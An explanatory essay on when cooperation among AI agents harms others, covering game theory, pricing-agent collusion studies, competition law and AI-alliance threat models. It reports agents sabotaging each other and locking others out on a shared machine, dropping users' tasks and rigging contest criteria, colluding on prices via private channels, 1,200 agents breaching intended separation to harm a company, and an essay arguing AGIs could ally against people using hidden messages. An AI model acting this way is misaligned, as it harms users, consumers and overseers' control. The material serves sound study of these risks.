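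The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, yet automating the requests cut its score from 50% to 17%. A constant unwillingness to help would not produce that drop. Automation may have produced more requests than the agents could handle. If so, the test partly measures how well they keep up with requests.

A bonus of $1,000 per shared piece, small next to the $10,000 value of a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output, though only to about half of the program's. Spelling out the best procedure raised o3's output by 83%. The model seems to have given less weight to the group's revenue than its instructions required, so developers can't infer an agent's w from its prompt.

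Across the eight models, performance was almost uncorrelated with general capability (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the gap between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can be worse at cooperating.

### Contradictory tasks on one system

Anthropic tested what happens when agents can't all complete their tasks. Three copies of a Claude model, working on the same machine, each had to rewrite the same program in a different new programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

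The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and with every model tested, they began sabotaging the others' work while protecting their own. This happened even between copies of the same model, because they had different instructions.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

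The truce rate measures how an episode ended, not how the agents behaved during it. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed this before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic therefore sees no simple link between capability and cooperation, since a more capable agent can also take forceful action faster. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the models differ in other ways, including their training.

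The agents' goals are only partly opposed. The program can end up in only one language, but an endless fight leaves the machine unusable for everyone, so all three could gain by ending it. In many of the successful episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a performance contest between the programming languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. A contest can end a conflict, but the agents first have to agree on the rules, which may decide who wins.

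### Disagreement over what is fair

Agents can run into the same difficulty when all of them want to cooperate. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates this with an asymmetric game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If only the second swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If only the first swerves, the first gets −1.5 and the second gets 2. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for each than swerving.

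When the game repeats, patient players can sustain many arrangements without crashing. Three of them look like this:

| Arrangement | Average for first driver | Average for second driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First always drives on | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| They take turns | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Second drives on in 12 of every 19 rounds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.79 |

Each arrangement can be justified by a principle. The first has the highest total payoff but gives the second driver only its minmax payoff. Taking turns gives each driver its minmax payoff plus half of the most it could gain above that. The last arrangement gives both drivers the same number of points.

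Now suppose the first driver expects to take turns and the second expects equal points. Over 38 rounds, the first plans to drive on 19 times and the second 24 times. That adds up to 43, so they crash at least five times. Each may then take a crash for a breach of the agreement and start punishing the other, although neither was trying to exploit anyone. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, this kind of dispute can arise even if both agents know all the payoffs.

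*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports such failures among learning agents. In its game, two agents choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher total, but Stravinsky gives an equal split. Agents trained with LOLA, which accounts for the other agent's learning, cooperated with separately trained partners in the prisoner's dilemma. In the concert game, however, different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate.

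As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tried giving agents several standards of fairness. When such an agent sees its partner following another acceptable standard, it picks a standard again at random instead of punishing. Pairs then failed only if they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one always ends up with the stubborn agent's preferred outcome. Developers therefore have a reason to build stubborn agents, and two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing.

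An agent can also gain by committing first. Clifton compares this to a game of Chicken in which one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, leaving the other to swerve, though they crash if both do it at the same time.

A shared reward could settle the concert dispute by favoring one side. If both agents gave the pair's average payoff a weight above 2/3, both would prefer Bach. The person whose agent then gets 1 instead of 2 might reasonably object to that weight. Choosing a group objective therefore involves choosing between standards of fairness.

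Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that we can't safely leave this problem to more intelligent systems. Any rule for settling a dispute about fairness will favour one side, so the agents may disagree about the rule too. An agent may also reject an offer it considers unfair, even if this leaves it much worse off, because a policy of rejecting such offers protects it from exploitation. The danger is greatest for systems developed separately, because each one learns in training to reach agreements with partners like those it has already met.

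Advanced agents might still reason their way to a standard they can all accept, but Torges sees no guarantee that training will favour this. He expects developers to find agreement easier because they don't yet know which standard will benefit their own system. Their situation is closer to a game in which both players simply want to make the same choice. This advantage shrinks as developers learn more about their systems' future goals and bargaining power.

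## When does cooperation among AI agents harm others?

Cooperation harms others when the cooperating agents, or the people they work for, gain at the expense of outsiders. Price-fixing is the clearest case. In several experiments, language models have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. A more speculative worry is that advanced AI systems with different goals could ally against people. The folk theorem can't separate harmful cooperation from useful cooperation because it involves only the players' payoffs.

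### A cartel in numbers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. At a price of p, customers buy 20 − p units in total. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. Each seller has a reason to undercut any price above 10, so competition drives the price down to 10 and neither makes a profit.

Many customers would have paid more than the price p. Consumer surplus is the total difference between what customers would have paid and what they do pay, which equals (20 − p)²/2 with this demand. The table compares the competitive price with the price that earns the sellers the most in total.

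| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Sellers hold the price | 15 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

The sellers gain 25 and their customers lose 37.5. The difference of 12.5 is the value lost because customers who would pay more than the product costs to make, but less than 15, no longer buy it.

If the sellers instead meet in every round and follow grim trigger, holding the price at 15 earns each of them 12.5 per round, for a discounted total of 12.5/(1 − δ). A seller who charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost 25 once, but the price then stays at 10 and the seller earns nothing more. Holding the price is therefore at least as profitable when 12.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 25, or δ ≥ 1/2.

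The threats that sustain a cartel could also protect a fishing lake, as noted in the first section. The folk theorem sets a minimum payoff for every player, but not for a cartel's customers or for people who will depend on the lake later.

Outsiders can also lose when agents fail to cooperate. In the example of two agents that each supply part of a service, Conitzer and Oesterheld assume that humanity wants a high-quality service, although humanity is "not a player in the game". The agents' undercutting, which protects the public in the pricing example, hurts it here.

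The patience condition does little to protect customers. It is the same for every price above 10 and up to 15, because undercutting always doubles a seller's profit for one round. With n sellers it becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. A seller who values next year's profit at 90% of this year's has a daily δ of about 0.9997, so software that can detect and respond to a rival's price cut within a day easily meets the condition. Public price listings help shoppers compare prices, but they also let sellers see the price cuts they have threatened to punish.

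### What pricing agents do

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can learn to make such threats on their own. Two Q-learners set prices for similar but not identical products, with δ at 0.95 and a memory of one round. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. In the main set-up, the figure was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

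To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program then lowered its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. The programs never learned grim trigger, probably because random exploration would soon have set it off.

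Two further checks support the view that threats kept the prices up. Profits fell close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory, and also when δ dropped to 0.35. But the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so a real shop was unlikely to use them.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a market for 300 rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise its user's long-run profit. It received past prices and its own sales, but it couldn't send messages and wasn't told that its rival was a computer. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts. Agents earned close to the monopoly profit when the prompt repeated that profit came first, and charged less when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A business could easily choose between such phrases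 without thinking about competitors.

When agents with the two prompts competed in one market, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent whose prompt mentioned lower prices earned more. Businesses that copy the more profitable prompt might therefore drift towards lower prices.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of retaliation affected the prices. They went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. This is good evidence that such plans influence prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war, so this fear is probably just part of the explanation.

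The result held with a different model. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents charged 1.79 on average, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Their profits were a little over 40% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) started agents near the competitive price to see whether they would stay there, and found that even a much smaller DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters, showed collusion.

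Cooperation among AI agents can harm sellers as well as consumers. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. When the prompt stressed that lower bids bring higher profits, each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, so the seller received about 77% of it. When the prompt stressed that higher bids win more often, the seller received almost the full value.

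Other experiments suggest that collusion between such agents is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient language-model agents, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. Less patient agents charged less, and a language model paired with a Q-learner did not settle on high prices within 1,000 rounds. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685 instead of 1.689. Their instruction did not include a discount factor, which may explain the difference.

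Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents in which every seller paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they used it to collude. One warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

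The version with messages is clear evidence of collusion. The version without them is harder to judge, because sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices under perfect competition. Anthropic classifies the matching prices as collusion but doesn't report how far above 10 they were.

There is less evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but better information about customers could raise markups without collusion.

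### What counts as collusion

Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. They point to an older experiment in which learning programs without memory kept prices even higher than programs with memory did. Programs without memory can't punish anyone, so their prices may have been high because they failed to find their best ones. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, under which learning algorithms collude whenever they produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to.

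*Sticky Collusion* (2026) shows why the definition matters. In a small pilot, pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents ran five markets for 30 rounds. Three pairs settled near the monopoly price, while the other two stayed above it, where even the sellers lose money by charging so much. The experiment then continued the three colluding markets for ten more rounds in three ways:

| Sellers | Rounds in which both prices stayed in the collusive range |
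|---|---|
| Both kept | 30 of 30 |
| One replaced by a new agent | 9 of 30 |
| Both replaced | 1 of 30 |

Replacing a seller seems to break up the cartel, but the new agents' customers paid more than the cartel's customers did. The new agents started near the highest price in their prompt, which was above the monopoly price. They had colluded under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, since they had no history to reward or punish.

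High prices cost customers the same whether agents set them by mistake or sustain them through threats, but the two causes call for different remedies. If agents overcharge by mistake, a more capable agent can win their customers by charging less, so businesses have a reason to switch to it. If agents keep prices high through threats, a more capable agent may find that undercutting them is unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should worry less about programs that optimise badly, because businesses would soon drop them.

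### Where the law draws the line

Liability under competition law depends mostly on whether the competitors agreed, rather than on whether they harmed others. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech given as head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, Glad (2026) insisted that software doesn't change the rule against price-fixing. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, requires "a meeting of the minds".

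Most cases so far concern several firms that use the same pricing software. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice reached a civil settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement does not ban the software or algorithmic pricing in general.

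Courts have disagreed about similar claims. In December 2024 a court in Seattle allowed a case against the software company Yardi to proceed, ruling that the claims could amount to price-fixing that courts condemn without studying the market. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*, the Justice Department had not brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool when Glad spoke in May 2026.

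Glad treated language models as an open question. If two competitors feed confidential data into one model, each knowing that its data will shape the other's prices, the department may treat this as an agreement. If people let autonomous agents coordinate for them, Glad would look for intent in their decision to rely on the system. Investigators might find such cases easier to prove, since every query to a model leaves a log.

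This approach could cover agents that fix prices in a private channel, at least if their owners knew. It is a poor fit for the agents in Fish and colleagues' study, which ran separately, saw only market data and were not told to coordinate. A prosecutor might therefore find high prices but no agreement.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and that an algorithm is common if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data.

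European law leaves a similar gap. Article 101 of the EU's treaty covers anticompetitive agreements, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain how it applies to competitors that work together. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) reports that the guidelines treat competitors as a likely cartel if they agree to use a common pricing algorithm or knowingly rely on the same outside provider to coordinate. The law firm Mills & Reeve says that feeding public data into pricing software is lawful. Business at OECD, which speaks for employers, notes that Article 101 doesn't cover tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to. It says this can sometimes be an abuse of a dominant position the firms hold jointly.

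Britain's competition authority has identified "agentic collusion" between rival firms' agents as a distinct risk, according to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*. Mondaq also reports that authorities hold companies responsible for what their automated systems do. That determines who would be liable, but not whether tacit collusion between agents is illegal.

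*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. A regulator could then test how an agent sets prices without proving an agreement. The tests would need to include several kinds of rival, since the results above vary with the prompt, the number of sellers and the mix of algorithms. Asking an agent whether it would collude wouldn't be enough either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

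### Would AIs with different goals ally against people?

Some safety proposals rely on AI systems to check one another, on the assumption that systems with different goals have no reason to be loyal to each other. The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail. Its argument has four main premises:

1. Several AI systems become much more capable than people, and none of them values people's interests for their own sake.
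2. People control resources that all of these systems want, so the systems could gain more by taking and dividing them than by working for people.
3. The systems can make agreements with one another and keep them.
4. People can't take part in these negotiations on equal terms, and the systems gain nothing by giving them a share.

If all four hold, the systems would do best by cooperating with each other at people's expense. As with the two sellers, they don't need to like each other or want the same things.

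The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the essay supports in several ways. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each can predict the others, as in Hofstadter's argument for cooperation. They might read one another's code, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. They might also hide messages in ordinary text. But according to the essay, none of this is necessary. It compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet more often and understand each other better, so each can offer the other a better deal than the tribe can.

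One obstacle to AI systems cooperating against people is that they may be unable to trust each other's commitments. Large neural networks are hard to check, as described earlier, and AI systems may find this no easier than people do. If the systems built a successor together, it would have to serve goals that they may be unable to write down. Frequent talks don't solve the problem, because an ally can break its word once people are out of the way and no longer enforce anything. The systems would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and agents that all want a deal can still fail to reach one, as the dispute between concert-goers showed.

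One reader of the essay objects that the colonial powers did fight each other, with local peoples choosing sides. The essayist replies by asking how often those peoples ended up better off. Both points seem right. There is little historical support for the idea that the strong reliably unite against the weak, but the weak can lose everything even while the strong are fighting each other. Distrust between AI systems would therefore make an alliance less likely, but it would not make people safe.

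The same reader doubts the first premise. If some systems care at least partly about people, those systems and the people they care about are natural allies, and the remaining systems have to fight them.

Even an AI system that doesn't care about people may gain by siding with them. Suppose ten systems could carry out a plan that is worth 10 to each of them if all ten stay loyal, and nothing if any of them reports it. People pay 5 for a report. If each of the other nine independently stays loyal with probability 0.95, joining the plan has an expected value of 10 × 0.95⁹, or about 6.3, which is more than the payment for reporting. A small drop in trust, to a probability of 0.9, lowers that value to about 3.9 and makes reporting the better choice.

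The essay's answer would be that people can offer very little compared with what the systems could take. If the plan is worth 100 to each system, joining is worth about 39 even when each of the other nine has a 0.9 chance of staying loyal. That figure assumes the nine act independently. If they are copies of one model that always act alike, the chance that they all stay loyal rises from 0.39 to 0.9, and joining the original plan is worth 9. Rewards for reporting should therefore work better among systems that differ from one another than among copies, which is a reason not to use a model as the only check on itself.

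Another reader argues that well-designed services avoid the problem entirely because they handle one request at a time and then forget it, which leaves them no opportunity to bargain. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the separation holds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate cooperated, some at a risk to their own scores, and harmed an outside company. The fourth premise and the possibility of unauthorised contact now look better supported than the claim that rivals would keep their agreements, because an alliance between systems with different goals would be harder to sustain than cooperation towards a shared aim.

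### Who gains, who pays, and who has a say

Tewolde recommends evaluating cooperation by asking who benefits and who is harmed, instead of treating more cooperation as safer. It also helps to ask whether the people harmed have a say. The table applies all three questions to cases from this and earlier sections.

| Case | Who gains | Who pays | Do they have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers hold the price at 15 | The sellers | Their customers | No |
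| Two agents keep their bids low | The bidders | The seller of the item | Only through the auction's rules |
| The fishers of Alanya take turns | The fishers | The fishers, who give up the best sites on most days | Yes, they made the rule |
| Agents with contradictory tasks agree on a truce | Everyone who needs the shared machine | Users whose tasks the agents drop | Yes, if the agents ask them first |

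If we asked only the second question, we would condemn too much, because competition also has losers, such as the seller whose rival charges less, and a catch limit can raise the price of fish for a while. The size of the gains and losses matters too. In the pricing example, the customers lose more than the sellers gain. But a net gain isn't enough. If a catch limit earns the fishers 25 and costs this year's buyers 10, the buyers are still worse off unless somebody compensates them or they accept the limit, for instance as voters who want the lake to last.

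To have a say, people must also know what is happening and be able to refuse. If one shop is expensive, a customer can buy elsewhere, but if every shop's agent holds the same price, the customer must pay it or go without. People who will need the lake in thirty years can't object at all, so someone has to represent them.

Designers can ask these questions before they give agents a way to cooperate. A private channel may help agents that share a fishery prevent overfishing, but it may also help agents that sell the catch raise its price. If buyers or a regulator can read the messages, they have at least a chance to object.
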